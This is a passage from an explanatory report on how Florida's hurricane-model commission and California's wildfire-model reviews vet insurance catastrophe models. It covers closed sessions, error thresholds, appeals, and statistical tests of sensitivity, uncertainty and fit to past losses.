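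In these cases the developers often found the errors themselves, prompted by the forms and the auditors' questions. Impact Forecasting found its coding error after noticing odd losses on a required form, and its copying error while answering the auditors' letter. Preparing for an audit may therefore catch as many errors as the visit does, but three audits are too few to establish that.

### The closed session

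The final meeting begins with a public presentation of the model. After that, only panel members, staff, auditors and the developer's people may stay. The closed session is allowed under a trade-secret exception to Florida's open-meetings law. The legislature created the exception in 2005, after developers had refused to reveal trade secrets in meetings that their competitors could attend.

Before the discussion starts, staff check that nobody outside can hear or record it. Phones and laptops stay out of reach unless the session needs them. The developer hands out numbered copies of its slides and secret forms, then collects them and everyone's notes before anyone leaves. Staff record the session electronically, as the law requires, but the public has no right to the recording and nobody transcribes it.

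The agenda includes selected slides from the audit, forms that show how protective features change losses, and any trade secret that the auditors recommended for discussion. Members question the developer, and the auditors attend to confirm that the developer is presenting the same information it showed them. If the trade secrets differ significantly from what the auditors saw, the panel suspends the review until they have examined the new material.

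Developers leave out anything that a contract with a third party forbids them to disclose. If a developer had fitted its damage curves to claims data covered by such a contract, members might have to vote without seeing the data.

Members may discuss only trade secrets in the closed session, and the developer must repeat in public any non-secret information it used there. They may not vote. The session does not even need a quorum, so some members could vote later without having heard the secret evidence. (California protects developers' secrets through confidentiality agreements instead.)

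### One failed standard fails the model

When the public meeting resumes, the chair goes through the standards in order. For each one, the developer must present evidence of compliance, such as figures or tables, and then the auditors and members can comment.

The panel usually votes by roll call on a whole group of standards at once. Six votes can cover all 38 standards, but any member can require a separate vote on any standard. Each vote needs a majority of the members present. If the model fails even one standard, the panel does not accept it.

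This rule makes sense for the scientific standards because each component of a model feeds the next, so an excellent wind component cannot make up for a poor damage curve. The rule is harder to defend for a standard such as G-4, which concerns the editing of the submission. It is less harsh than it sounds, because modelers have earlier chances to correct faults.

The Florida Commission lists the models it has accepted since 1996. Seven developers had models accepted under the 2021 standards, and all but Applied Research Associates had models accepted under the 2023 standards. The list includes only acceptances, so it does not show whether a missing developer failed, withdrew or never applied.

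A developer whose model is accepted receives a letter, with a copy to the state's insurance regulator. The acceptance covers one named version of the model on named platforms, and only with the settings the panel approved for Florida rate filings. The letter describes the model as "sufficiently accurate and reliable" for projecting losses. This wording is more cautious than the panel's general finding about accepted models.

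### Appeals

A developer whose model fails has thirty days to appeal in writing. The developer must identify the disputed standards and supply supporting data. The panel meets in public within sixty days and may ask for more information.

The same panel members who rejected the model hear the appeal. They first vote on whether to reconsider the model, then vote separately on each standard they reopen. New evidence can also count against the developer, since the panel may reopen standards the model had already passed. If the model fails again, the decision is final and the developer has to wait for the next revision of the standards.

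A developer that failed in mid-2027 would need to apply under the standards due that October. If the next cycle keeps the present timetable, the panel would not vote on its model until mid-2029. Acceptances under the 2025 standards expire four years after the standards' publication. If the same rule applies to the 2023 standards, acceptance of the developer's older model would expire in November 2027, and insurers could not use either version in new Florida rate filings for more than a year.

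### When the model in use differs from the accepted one

Acceptance applies to an exact version of the model. If a developer later finds that its clients are using a slightly different version, perhaps because of a coding error, it must notify the panel without delay and explain the cause, the effect on losses and how it will prevent a recurrence. It must also complete five forms for both versions. The chair and at least three auditors then verify the effect on losses.

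The next step depends on the largest change in loss cost across ZIP Codes and the largest change in probable maximum loss across return periods, such as 1 in 100 years.

| Type | Change in results | Example for a loss cost of $2.00 | Developer's task | Status of the acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Stays at $2.00 | Document the difference | Continues if the documents arrive on time |
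| II | Loss costs move by no more than 1%, and no probable maximum loss changes in its third significant digit | Moves to $2.01 | Correct the model within 14 days | Continues unless the developer misses the deadline |
| III | Any larger change | Moves to $2.04 | Correct the model within 60 days | Suspended at once; the panel withdraws it if the developer misses the deadline |

If a loss cost is $2.00 per $1,000 of insured value, a move to $2.01 is a change of 0.5%, which is Type II. A move to $2.02 is exactly 1% and still Type II, because a Type III change must exceed 1%. A move to $2.04 is 2%, which is Type III, so the panel suspends the acceptance. On a $300,000 house, that change amounts to $12 a year. A change of more than 1% in a single ZIP Code, up or down, is enough to trigger the suspension.

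The test for a probable maximum loss compares the two models' figures after rounding to three significant digits. Suppose the accepted model gives a 1-in-100 loss of $62.34 billion, which rounds to $62.3 billion. If the version in use gives $62.31 billion, that rounds to the same figure and the difference is Type II. If it gives $62.36 billion, that rounds to $62.4 billion and the difference is Type III.

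Because of rounding, the rise from $62.34 billion to $62.36 billion suspends the acceptance, although it is only $20 million, or 0.03%. A rise from $62.26 billion to $62.34 billion is four times as large but would not suspend it, because both figures round to $62.3 billion. The panel is more lenient when a developer runs the same model on two platforms. It allows the probable maximum losses from the two platforms to differ by up to 0.5%, so one could give $62.0 billion and the other $62.3 billion. A percentage limit for errors would avoid the inconsistency.

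These limits are much smaller than the changes a full review can approve. Impact Forecasting's version 3.0 raised average statewide losses by 20.1%, and the panel accepted it after the auditors examined the causes. The three types govern changes made to a model without such a review.

For a Type II or Type III difference, the panel reviews and votes on the corrected model, which gets a new version number but keeps the old expiry date. While a model's acceptance is suspended, insurers would presumably have to use another accepted model to support new rate filings.

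The procedure relies heavily on developers to report their own errors. A developer that reports a Type III difference immediately loses its acceptance, at least for a time, which gives it a reason not to search hard for errors. The panel and its auditors can also find a difference during a review, but regular audits are two years apart.

### Interim updates

Developers often update their software between reviews. Many of these updates have nothing to do with Florida, such as those that change only an earthquake model on the same platform. If the Florida results stay exactly the same, the developer can use a short procedure. A senior officer, an actuary, a statistician and a computer scientist certify that the update has no effect on Florida losses, and the chair consults at least three auditors. They can ask for the complete results if they are not convinced. For an update to the platform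 alone, the chair needs to consult only two auditors, and clients may use the new platform for up to sixty days while they wait for the letter.

Updates to location data are an exception because they can change losses. The postal service adds and retires ZIP Codes, and the central point that represents a ZIP Code in the model may move. The developer must map the changes and list every central point that has moved by a mile or more. It must also explain any loss cost that has changed by more than 1%. The chair can approve the update if the changes in losses follow logically from the changes in location.

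What happens after a 4% change in a loss cost therefore depends on the cause. The chair may approve the change if a ZIP Code's central point has moved closer to the coast, but the panel suspends the model if a coding error caused the change.

A developer may also update its hurricane model to keep it consistent with its flood model. The chair can approve minor differences or refer larger ones to the full panel. If the panel rejects a location or consistency update, the developer cannot appeal, but the version already accepted remains valid.

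### Expiry

None of these procedures lets a developer introduce general improvements to a model partway through a cycle. New storm data or better damage curves normally have to wait for the next full review. This prevents unreviewed changes from affecting insurance rates, but it also means that rates continue to rely on older science. The reference storm record in the 2025 standards ends with the 2024 season, so a model that uses it will be missing at least four complete hurricane seasons when its acceptance expires on 1 November 2029.

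Under Florida law, insurers may continue to use a model in rate filings for 120 days after its acceptance expires, in this case until 1 March 2030.

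## Testing a model's sensitivity, uncertainty and fit to past losses

Six of Florida's hurricane standards are statistical. Some compare a model with the record of past storms or with insurers' claims, and others examine only how the model behaves. Standard A-8, one of the actuarial standards, adds checks on whether the results are logical.

| Standard | What reviewers check | Observed data needed |
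|---|---|---|
| S-1 | Whether the model's results fit the historical record | Past storms, winds and damage |
| S-2 | Which inputs most change the size of the loss | None |
| S-3 | Which inputs cause most of the spread in the loss | None |
| S-4 | Whether the developer simulated enough years | None |
| S-5 | Whether the model reproduces insurers' losses from known hurricanes | Past storms and insurers' claims |
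| S-6 | Whether simulated and historical storms give similar average yearly losses | Past storms, but no claims |
| A-8 | Whether losses rise and fall with the risk | None |

The forms are not numbered to match the standards. Form S-6, the most elaborate, provides evidence for Standards S-2 and S-3, and Form S-5 belongs to Standard S-6.

### Fit to the storm record

A developer fits probability distributions to historical data, such as the number of hurricanes in a year, and then draws simulated storms from them. Standard S-1 requires the results to agree statistically with the historical data, and the developer must justify any differences. For each storm characteristic, the developer reports the distribution it chose, the years of data it used to fit it and the years it used to check the fit. It also reports a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one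 if the distribution is right. A low p-value is evidence against the distribution.

The Florida Commission warns that the chi-square test, a common test of fit, may not be rigorous enough. Its own hurricane count, printed on Form M-4, can illustrate the problem. From 1900 to 2024, 75 hurricanes made landfall in Florida, or 0.6 a year. The simplest distribution for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that storms arrive independently at a constant average rate.

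| Hurricanes in the year | Years observed | Years expected under a Poisson distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 68.6 |
| 1 | 31 | 41.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 12.3 |
| 3 or more | 4 | 2.9 |

The chi-square test squares each difference between observed and expected, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results. Here the total is 4.44, which gives a p-value of about 11% under the textbook rule, so the Poisson distribution passes at the customary 5% threshold. But many statisticians would merge the last two rows, because an expected count below five makes the test unreliable. The total then hardly changes, at 4.42, but with fewer rows the p-value drops to about 3.6% and the distribution fails. A developer could therefore pass or fail with the same data and distribution, depending on how it grouped the years.

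The record contains even less evidence about the most destructive storms. Only three of the 75 hurricanes came ashore in Florida as category 5: the Labor Day hurricane of 1935, Andrew in 1992 and Michael in 2018. Three events in 125 years is a rate of 0.024 a year, or once in about 42 years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.07 a year, or from once in 200 years to once in 14. A test of fit can reject a rate outside that range but can do little to choose between the rates inside it. A model also needs a rate of category 5 landfalls for southwest Florida, although none occurred there in the whole period.

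Standard S-1 also covers wind speeds. According to the Florida Commission's report on the audit at Florida International University, the auditors asked how the researchers had calculated their model's bias. For winds above 56 mph, the model's speeds averaged 3.3 mph higher than the observed ones. The researchers had not checked the winds of other recent hurricanes because they no longer had the software that produced the observed wind maps.

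A few miles per hour can matter because damage rises steeply with wind speed. *Demonstration Uncertainty/Sensitivity Analysis for Modeling Hurricane Effects* (Iman, Johnson and Schroeder, 2001) uses a simple curve in which damage grows with the cube of the number of mph above 50, so a rise from 100 to 103.3 mph increases damage by about 21%. The university's own curves are different, so this figure is only a rough guide. S-1 sets no maximum for such a bias.

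### Form S-6: 300 storms over southern Florida

Sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs most affect the size of a model's output. Uncertainty analysis measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the spread in that output. Developers all use the same hypothetical storms for Form S-6, so the results of both analyses can be compared across developers.

The form provides 100 combinations of inputs for each of three hurricane categories (1, 3 and 5). It has six named inputs, plus an optional seventh that the developer can choose.

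| Input | Meaning | Category 1 | Category 3 | Category 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central pressure (millibars) | Air pressure in the eye; lower means a stronger storm | 975–990 | 945–960 | 900–920 |
| Radius of maximum wind (miles) | Distance from the centre to the strongest winds | 12–40 | 8–40 | 5–25 |
| Forward speed (mph) | How fast the whole storm moves | 10–20 | 10–20 | 10–20 |
| Windfield shape | How wind speed changes with distance from the centre | Developer's own range | Developer's own range | Developer's own range |
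| Conversion factor | Ratio of surface wind to the wind higher up | 0.80–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Far-field pressure (millibars) | Air pressure outside the storm | 1006–1020 | 1006–1020 | 1006–1020 |

Models describe the shape of the windfield in different ways, so the form provides quantiles for that input instead of values. For a quantile of 0.345, the developer uses the value at or below which 34.5% of its own distribution for the input lies.

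The combinations come from Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into 100 equally likely intervals, takes one value from each and combines the values of the different inputs at random. The sample therefore covers every part of each input's range, which 100 random draws would not guarantee. *Illustration of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis* (Helton and Davis, 2001) found that Latin hypercube samples tended to give more stable results than random ones.

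Each storm starts nine miles off the coast near Miami and moves due west for 12 hours. It crosses a grid of 840 points about three miles apart, of which 682 are on land. Each land point has an identical house insured for $100,000. The house is a one-storey masonry building with a shingle roof and no shutters, built in 1995. The policy covers only the building and has no deductible. The total insured value is 682 × $100,000 = $68.2 million.

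For each combination of inputs, the developer adds up the losses at all 682 points and divides by $68.2 million. The form illustrates the format with three category 5 storms:

| Storm | Total loss | Share of $68.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | $4,767,326 | 6.99% |
| 36 | $4,365,003 | 6.40% |
| 37 | $2,531,948 | 3.71% |

Storm 35 costs nearly twice as much as storm 37, although both are category 5 and follow the same track. (The form calls these shares loss costs, but each describes a single storm, not a yearly average.)

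The developer also reports the average loss at each point over the 100 combinations, and plots the resulting 2,046 averages for the three categories as contour maps. An unexplained jump between neighbouring points could reveal an error in the code.

### Why all the inputs vary together

The Florida Commission rejects the simpler method of changing one input at a time while holding the others fixed, because that method cannot detect interactions between inputs or account for correlations among them.

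As an invented example of an interaction, suppose a storm's loss in millions of dollars is its size score multiplied by its strength score, and each score is equally likely to be 1 or 3. A storm with two scores of 1 costs $1 million. Raising either score alone to 3 adds $2 million. Raising both brings the loss to $9 million, an increase of $8 million. Someone who had tested the inputs separately might expect an increase of only $4 million.

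Correlations matter because some characteristics of real hurricanes tend to occur together. Very intense storms are often compact, so a low central pressure tends to go with a small radius. For category 5 storms, Form S-6 reflects this tendency by specifying a rank correlation of 0.3 between central pressure and radius. A rank correlation measures how closely two inputs follow the same order, on a scale from −1 to 1. The form's other named inputs are uncorrelated.

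### Measuring sensitivity

To measure sensitivity, the developer fits a linear regression to the 100 results for a category. The regression gives each input a coefficient b, which is the change in loss for a change of one unit in that input while the other inputs stay the same. Those coefficients are hard to compare because one is in dollars per millibar and another in dollars per mile. The standardized regression coefficient (SRC) removes the units:

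SRC = b × (standard deviation of the input) ÷ (standard deviation of the loss)

A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. For category 5 storms, the radius of maximum wind has a standard deviation of about 4.1 miles under the form's distribution. An SRC of 0.94 for the radius means that if the radius is 4.1 miles larger and the other inputs are the same, the loss is 0.94 standard deviations higher. A negative SRC means that the loss falls as the input rises.

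The 2001 demonstration shows how a simple correlation between an input and the result can mislead. Iman and colleagues looked at wind speed at one point on the track of their category 5 storms, one hour into the simulation. Central pressure had a correlation of +0.187 with wind speed there, even though higher pressure means a weaker storm, because the higher-pressure storms in that sample were also larger, and larger storms brought stronger winds to that point. The regression separated the effects of pressure and size and gave central pressure an SRC of −0.212, the sign expected from physics.

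The correlation between pressure and radius was 0.490, and radius had an SRC of 0.808, so the indirect effect of pressure through radius was 0.490 × 0.808 = 0.396. Adding the direct effect of −0.212 gives 0.184, almost exactly the simple correlation. The small remainder comes from the other two inputs.

### Measuring uncertainty

The measure for uncertainty analysis is the expected percentage reduction (EPR). It estimates how much of the variance in the loss would disappear, on average, if the exact value of one input were known. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. With Y for the loss and X for the input, the formula is:

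EPR = 100% × Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

The term E[Y | X] is the average loss for a given value of the input. If that average changes a great deal as the input changes, the input accounts for much of the variance. Iman and colleagues estimate the EPR in four steps:

1. Run the model on all 100 combinations and calculate the variance of the losses.
2. Run it again with the 100 values of one input, while every other input stays at its average.
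3. Divide the variance of the second set of losses by the variance of the first.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other inputs.

With six inputs and three categories, this method adds 1,800 runs to the original 300.

The Florida Commission publishes the results of a demonstration, which used a stand-in vulnerability function from the Professional Team.

| Input | Category 1 SRC | Category 1 EPR | Category 3 SRC | Category 3 EPR | Category 5 SRC | Category 5 EPR |
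|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central pressure | −0.39 | 14.2% | −0.23 | 5.3% | −0.13 | 2.8% |
| Radius of maximum wind | 0.44 | 16.9% | 0.70 | 43.7% | 0.94 | 88.7% |
| Forward speed | 0.07 | 0.6% | −0.05 | 0.1% | −0.04 | 0.0% |
| Windfield shape | 0.60 | 37.6% | 0.38 | 12.1% | 0.11 | 1.7% |
| Conversion factor | 0.36 | 15.0% | 0.43 | 15.7% | 0.34 | 12.8% |
| Far-field pressure | 0.09 | 1.4% | 0.12 | 0.8% | 0.06 | 0.7% |
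| Total | | 86% | | 78% | | 107% |

For category 1, the shape of the windfield matters most, with an SRC of 0.60 and an EPR of 37.6%. For category 5, the radius of maximum wind matters by far the most, with an SRC of 0.94 and an EPR of 88.7%. This is probably because category 5 winds cause severe damage wherever the core of the storm passes, so the total loss depends mainly on how many houses the core covers. In a category 1 storm, wind speeds at many houses are close to the speed at which damage begins, so small differences in the windfield determine which houses suffer losses.

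The two measures can give different rankings. In category 1, central pressure ranks third by SRC and fourth by EPR, and the conversion factor has those ranks swapped. The Florida Commission cautions that a developer's own results may differ significantly from those in the demonstration.

The developer can use the results to decide where better data would help most. In the demonstration, more precise data on the radius of category 5 storms would reduce the uncertainty far more than better data on their forward speed. Standards S-2 and S-3 require the developer to justify its response to the analyses, even if it decided to do nothing.

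### Why the squared SRC is close to the EPR

If the model were exactly linear, the other measure would equal the square of the SRC. With every other input at its average, the loss would change by b for each unit of the chosen input, so the variance of the loss would be b² times the variance of that input. Dividing that variance by the total variance of the loss gives the square of the SRC.

The published figures come close to this. For the radius in category 5, 0.9397² is 88.3%, compared with an EPR of 88.7%. For the windfield shape in category 1, 0.5995² is 35.9%, compared with an EPR of 37.6%. The match is poorer for the radius in category 3, where the square is 48.9% and the EPR is 43.7%, which suggests that the loss does not respond linearly to the inputs.

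The EPRs would add up to 100% if the model were linear and its inputs uncorrelated. In the invented example, the four possible losses are $1 million, $3 million, $3 million and $9 million, with an average of $4 million and a variance of 9. When the strength score stays at its average of 2, the loss is either $2 million or $6 million and the variance is 4. The EPR of the size score is therefore 4/9, or 44%. The strength score has the same EPR, so the two add up to 89%. The remaining 11% comes from the interaction between the scores, which disappears when one of them stays fixed.

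Damage does not rise in proportion to wind speed, and a change in one input can alter the effect of another. Both facts can also explain the totals of 86% for category 1 and 78% for category 3.

The total of 107% for category 5 has a different main cause, the correlation between central pressure and radius. A higher central pressure lowers the loss, but it tends to come with a larger radius, which raises the loss. The two effects partly cancel in the 100 original runs, which reduces the total variance. They cannot cancel in the later runs, where only one input varies. In a linear model, the cancellation would equal 2 × 0.3 × (−0.133) × 0.940 = −0.075, or about 7.5% of the variance. Subtracting this 7.5% from the unrounded total of 106.7% leaves 99.2%. The calculation is approximate because it treats the rank correlation as an ordinary one.

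### What the sensitivity and uncertainty tests miss

Neither analysis compares the model with actual losses, so neither would detect a coding error that halved every loss the model produces. Every SRC would stay the same, because the regression coefficients and the standard deviation of the loss would both be halved. Every EPR would also stay the same, because both variances would fall to a quarter of their correct values.

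A model can therefore behave in a stable and sensible way and still be wrong about damage. According to Guy Carpenter's *Model Change Management* (2024), recent US hurricanes revealed that version 22 of RiskLink, a widely used commercial model, had underestimated the vulnerability of certain types of property.

The form also holds some of the most important sources of uncertainty constant. It uses the same track for every storm and one type of house, and it does not vary how often hurricanes occur. A different track can greatly change the loss. Estimates of losses from Hurricane Charley in 2004 rose from $2–3 billion to as much as $50 billion while the storm seemed to be heading for the Tampa Bay area, before it came ashore farther south (Iman, Johnson and Watson, 2005, *Sensitivity Analysis for Computer Model Projections of Hurricane Losses*). A separate form on probable maximum losses partly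 makes up for these omissions. It requires a lower and an upper estimate for each loss level, and an explanation of how uncertainty about vulnerability affects them.

The results also depend on the ranges that the form prescribes. Halving the standard deviation of the radius for category 5 storms would cut the radius's share of the variance from 89% to roughly 60%, without any change to the model. Using the same ranges makes developers' results comparable, but a high EPR may partly reflect a wide range.

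The 2025 standards require Form S-6 only from new developers and from those that have changed their windfield model in a way that could alter the conclusions. For the others, the auditors review whatever analyses the developer has. At Florida International University in May 2025, the auditors verified compliance with both standards after discussing analyses that the researchers had submitted in 2010. That may be reasonable if the wind equations have not changed, but it means nobody had repeated the tests on the current version. The Florida Commission will require the form from every developer under the 2027 standards, and at least at every other revision after that.

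### Simulating enough years

A model's average yearly loss also contains some random error, because the developer simulates a limited number of years. Standard S-4 requires this sampling error to be negligible in every county. The Florida Commission defines negligible as a standard error below 2.5% of the estimated loss cost. For independent simulated years, the formula is:

standard error = (standard deviation of yearly losses) ÷ √(number of simulated years)

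The three-event catalogue from the first section has an average yearly loss of $7.9 million and a standard deviation of about $62.5 million, because most years have no loss and a few have very large ones. After 10,000 simulated years, the standard error would be $0.625 million, or 7.9% of the average. The developer would have to simulate about 100,000 years to bring it below 2.5%. Halving the error takes four times as many years, although some developers use sampling designs that reach the target with fewer.

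Florida International University simulated 62,000 years, and its standard errors were below 2.5% in every county. The standards require auditors to look at Nassau County in particular, probably because hurricanes seldom make landfall in that northeastern corner of the state. With losses so rare, the average takes more simulated years to stabilize. The reference set has only three landfalls in that region since 1900, none above category 2.

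Simulating more years cannot correct a wrong assumption. If the true rate of event C in the catalogue is twice what the developer assumes, the estimated average would be 25% too low even if the sampling error were close to zero. All 62,000 years of the university's simulation depend on distributions that come from a much shorter historical record.

### Logical relationships

Standard A-8 tests relationships that should hold whatever the true level of risk, so it can reveal errors in a model without data from an actual hurricane. For example, the loss cost must fall as the deductible rises, all else being equal. If the $300,000 house from the first section suffers $60,000 of damage, the insurer pays $54,000 when the deductible is 2% of the insured value and $45,000 when it is 5%. A model that gave a higher loss cost for the larger deductible would contain an error.

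For this test, the developer runs the model on a standard set of invented policies at prescribed locations across Florida. The developer varies the deductible and plots the results for each location, so reviewers can see anywhere the order reverses. The form also covers year of construction, building strength and number of storeys. The developer may treat the completed form as a trade secret.

A-8 is stricter about some relationships than others. Loss costs "shall decrease" as deductibles increase, because that follows from arithmetic. They "cannot increase" as construction quality improves, but they may stay the same.

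These checks are easy to run and can expose faults in code or data, but they test only the order of the results. If the model wrongly halved the damage to the house, the insurer would pay $24,000 with the smaller deductible and $15,000 with the larger one, which is still the correct order.

### Reproducing losses from known hurricanes

An error that halves every loss should be easiest to find under Standard S-5, which compares the model's estimates of past losses with claims data from more than two insurers, including Citizens. The estimates must be unbiased. The comparison must cover Hurricanes Irma (2017), Michael (2018) and Ian (2022), and any available data from Helene and Milton (both 2024). Homes on personal policies and commercial residential buildings, such as apartment blocks, need separate tests.

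The developer compares the insurer's actual losses with the modelled losses, both as a share of the insured value. If an insurer covered $1 billion of property in the area and paid $20 million, its actual losses were 2% of the insured value. The developer also breaks the results down by categories such as construction type, coverage or county, and plots modelled against actual losses. This can reveal errors that cancel out in the total, for example if the model overestimates losses for masonry houses and underestimates them for wooden ones.

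The developer's own model must generate the winds from the storm's characteristics rather than take them from a published map, so the test covers both the wind and the damage calculations. As with the early estimate of Hurricane Andrew's losses, the test does not check the frequency the model assigns to such storms.

S-5 has no numerical pass mark, which leaves much to the auditors' judgement, as the audit at Florida International University shows. The researchers had 12 comparisons of actual and modelled losses for commercial residential buildings. When the auditors asked for statistical tests, the researchers presented a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between the two sets of losses could plausibly be zero. The p-value was 0.0571, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The Florida Commission's report records "insufficient evidence of a difference", and the auditors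 verified that the model met the standard.

That result only weakly supports the model. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference barely includes zero and extends to about twice the observed difference. With a thirteenth comparison and the same average difference and spread, the p-value would have fallen below 0.05. This kind of test is easier to pass with less data, because a small sample seldom provides strong evidence of a difference. A stricter rule would require the developer to show that any bias is smaller than a stated limit, but some developers might not have enough claims data to do so.

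The claims data also had problems. The university left Hurricane Ian out of its statistical analyses because it had too few claims from that storm, and it could not resolve problems in its Hurricane Michael data at the time. The model covers only wind damage, but the researchers could not separate out any flood losses included in insurers' claims. A difference between actual and modelled losses might therefore come from the model, the claims or both.

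The comparison was also not fully independent. The researchers told the auditors that they used historical claims both to calibrate and to validate their vulnerability functions. A new hurricane provides a fairer test if the developer records its estimate before seeing the claims.

### Comparing long-run averages

Standard S-6 requires the developer to compare two estimates of the whole state's average yearly loss. For one, the developer runs the historical storms through its model, using the buildings that insurers cover today, and averages the losses over the years of the record. The other is the average from the model's full catalogue of simulated storms. The difference has to be reasonable "by established statistical expectations and norms", and the developer reports a 95% confidence interval for the difference.

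Neither average uses insurers' claims, although the standard refers to "historical" loss costs. Both averages rely on the model's own vulnerability functions, so an error that halved all damage would halve both and leave their ratio unchanged. The comparison can reveal a catalogue with too many or too few severe storms, or with storms in the wrong places.

The power of a test against past losses depends on the length of the record. Suppose the standard deviation of Florida's yearly losses is twice their average. Over 125 years, the standard error of the historical average would be 2 ÷ √125, or about 18% of the average, and the 95% margin would be about 35% either way. If a model's simulated average were 30% below the historical average, its developer could still report that the difference was within the expected statistical error. Halving that margin would require a 500-year record.

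## Checking models that contain trade secrets: California's wildfire reviews

Florida's panel hears trade secrets in a closed session and publishes most of the rest. California could not copy this arrangement because state law makes public anything an insurer gives the insurance commissioner to support a rate. Instead, California had a department official examine private models before anyone formally submitted them to the commissioner.

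### Proposition 103 and the ban on wildfire models

California voters passed Proposition 103, a ballot measure, in 1988. It forbids excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory rates and requires insurers to file a complete application to change a rate (California Department of Insurance, *Mitigation in Rating Plans and Wildfire Risk Models Initial Statement of Reasons*, 2022). Section 1861.07 of the Insurance Code opens the information in these applications to public inspection and overrides the usual protection for trade secrets. Consumer Watchdog (2024), an advocacy group that often challenges rate filings, argues that this rule has no exceptions and cites a 2004 decision of the California Supreme Court.

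The ban on wildfire models came from the regulations that carry out the measure. The California Department of Insurance's *Catastrophe Modeling and Ratemaking Workshop Draft Text of Regulation* (2024) shows the old wording, which defined an insurer's projected losses as its historic losses per insured property, adjusted for catastrophes and trends. This method suited a law built on public scrutiny, because an outsider can check an average of past claims but not a private simulation. Insurers already used private models for earthquake cover.

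By 2025, every other state let insurers use wildfire models to set rates, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Department of Insurance expanding coverage for Californians who need it most* (2025). The department blamed the old method, which relied on past losses, for sudden rate increases after major fires. It also objected that this method gave no credit for the billions of dollars that homeowners, utilities and governments had spent on reducing fire risk.

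### What the December 2024 rule changed

Since 12 December 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Use of Catastrophe Models* has allowed insurers to base the wildfire part of their rates on a model. The insurer must prove that the model uses what the commissioner considers the best available science, and that its use of the model gives the most actuarially sound estimate of its losses. It must also show that the model accounts for measures such as forest management and prescribed burning.

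In return, the insurer has to sell more cover where fires are likely. According to Sumagaysay (2026), in *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies*, it has three options:

- hold a share of the high-risk market equal to at least 85% of its statewide share;
- increase its policies in those areas by 5%;
- achieve the 5% by taking customers from the FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort.

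Under the first option, for example, an insurer with 10% of the statewide market would need 8.5% of the market in high-risk areas. If those areas had a million insured homes, it would have to cover 85,000 of them.

### How a PRID review works

The same rulemaking created the California Code of Regulations' *Pre-Application Required Information Determination ("PRID") Procedure*, under which a department official called the Model Advisor decides what information about a model an insurer must include in a later rate application. The first Model Advisor, Kara Voss, came from the department's climate branch and had worked on wildfire and flood models, according to the California Department of Insurance's *In a California first, Commissioner Lara announces enforcement of regulation*. The Model Advisor may hire outside consultants.

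A review has five main steps:

1. The developer, or anyone else, petitions for a review of a named version of the model. The Model Advisor announces the petition within three business days and rules on it within ten business days of receiving it. The department can also start a review itself.
2. Outsiders have five business days after the Model Advisor announces the review to ask to take part.
3. Within 15 business days of the start, each party declares any commercial interest in the model and signs a confidentiality agreement, or the Model Advisor imposes a protective order.
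4. The parties question the developer, obtain documents and may present expert witnesses. The Model Advisor normally closes the record within 90 business days of the confidentiality order.
5. The Model Advisor issues a determination within another 15 business days, or declines to issue one.

Under the confidentiality terms, participants may not share what they learn, even with colleagues outside the review, and must return or destroy the material afterwards. The Model Advisor can withhold particularly sensitive information from a competitor, but not from a party that represents consumers.

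A determination is valid for four years, and any insurer can rely on it. It lapses early if the developer makes a substantive change to the model. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for such a change, so California leaves more to judgement than Florida, which suspends a model if an error changes a loss cost by more than 1%.

The procedure is voluntary. If a model has no determination, the insurer must submit answers to the department's entire checklist with its application, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Catastrophe Model Form*. With a determination, the developer knows in advance what will become public. A developer that finds the list too revealing can still keep it secret. According to the department's *PRID Procedure Q&A* (2025), nothing on the list becomes public until an insurer files a rate application that relies on the model.

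### The public checklist

The California Department of Insurance's *Wildfire Catastrophe Model Checklist* (2025) resembles Florida's standards. It has general, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computing sections. A section on fire hazard replaces the one on meteorology, and another section covers how the insurer uses the model. Developers may have to provide maps of burn probability, distributions of fire sizes, comparisons with past fires and probable maximum losses for California. The common reference record of fires runs from 1970 to 2020, which is less than half as long as Florida's hurricane record. A developer may also use a larger set of its own.

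The checklist is in some ways less strict than Florida's requirements. A PRID review does not require the signed expert certificates that Florida collects for each group of standards. Developers may test sensitivity by varying one input at a time, a method the Florida Commission rejects because it misses interactions between inputs. The department also describes the checklist as a guide to what the Model Advisor may request, so two developers need not provide the same information.

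The department completed its first three reviews before it finished the checklist's appendix of test cases in December 2025. For those reviews, it used test cases from a preliminary stage.

### The first reviews

The department had dealt with four models by August 2025.

| Model | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotality (formerly CoreLogic), version 22.1 | Model Advisor declined to issue a determination | 30 May 2025 |
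| Verisk, version 4.0.0 | Determination | 24 July 2025 |
| Karen Clark & Company, version 3.0 | Determination | 31 July 2025 |
| Moody's, version 2.0 | Determination | By 1 August 2025 |

The California Department of Insurance's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025) describes a substantial review of Verisk's model. The Model Advisor read confidential documents on the methodology, logs of inputs and outputs, version records and a worksheet that tested how the model places addresses on a map. In 13 meetings, Verisk demonstrated the model as a customer would use it and then explained its hazard, vulnerability, financial and computing components.

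Verisk also ran test cases designed by the Model Advisor. These varied the vegetation that fuels a fire, the features of buildings and their plots, and policy terms. The Model Advisor concluded that the results "logically align" with the methodology and with the validation results that Verisk had disclosed.

A week later, the California Department of Insurance issued a nearly identical letter on Karen Clark & Company's model, after ten meetings. The Model Advisor had admitted two outside organisations to that review, but both withdrew. The letter does not give their reasons.

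An insurer that relies on either model must submit all the model information specified in the determination, worksheets completed with its own data, and a copy of the letter. The developer supplies the model information to the insurer. The Model Advisor keeps a copy of that information so the department can check that the developer has not altered it.

The letters contain no loss estimates, error rates or comparisons with claims from past fires, and they do not show whether the Model Advisor found any errors. They also do not list the required information, which stays confidential until an insurer files. Florida's audit reports, by contrast, list the auditors' questions standard by standard and describe errors such as the faulty code in Impact Forecasting's model.

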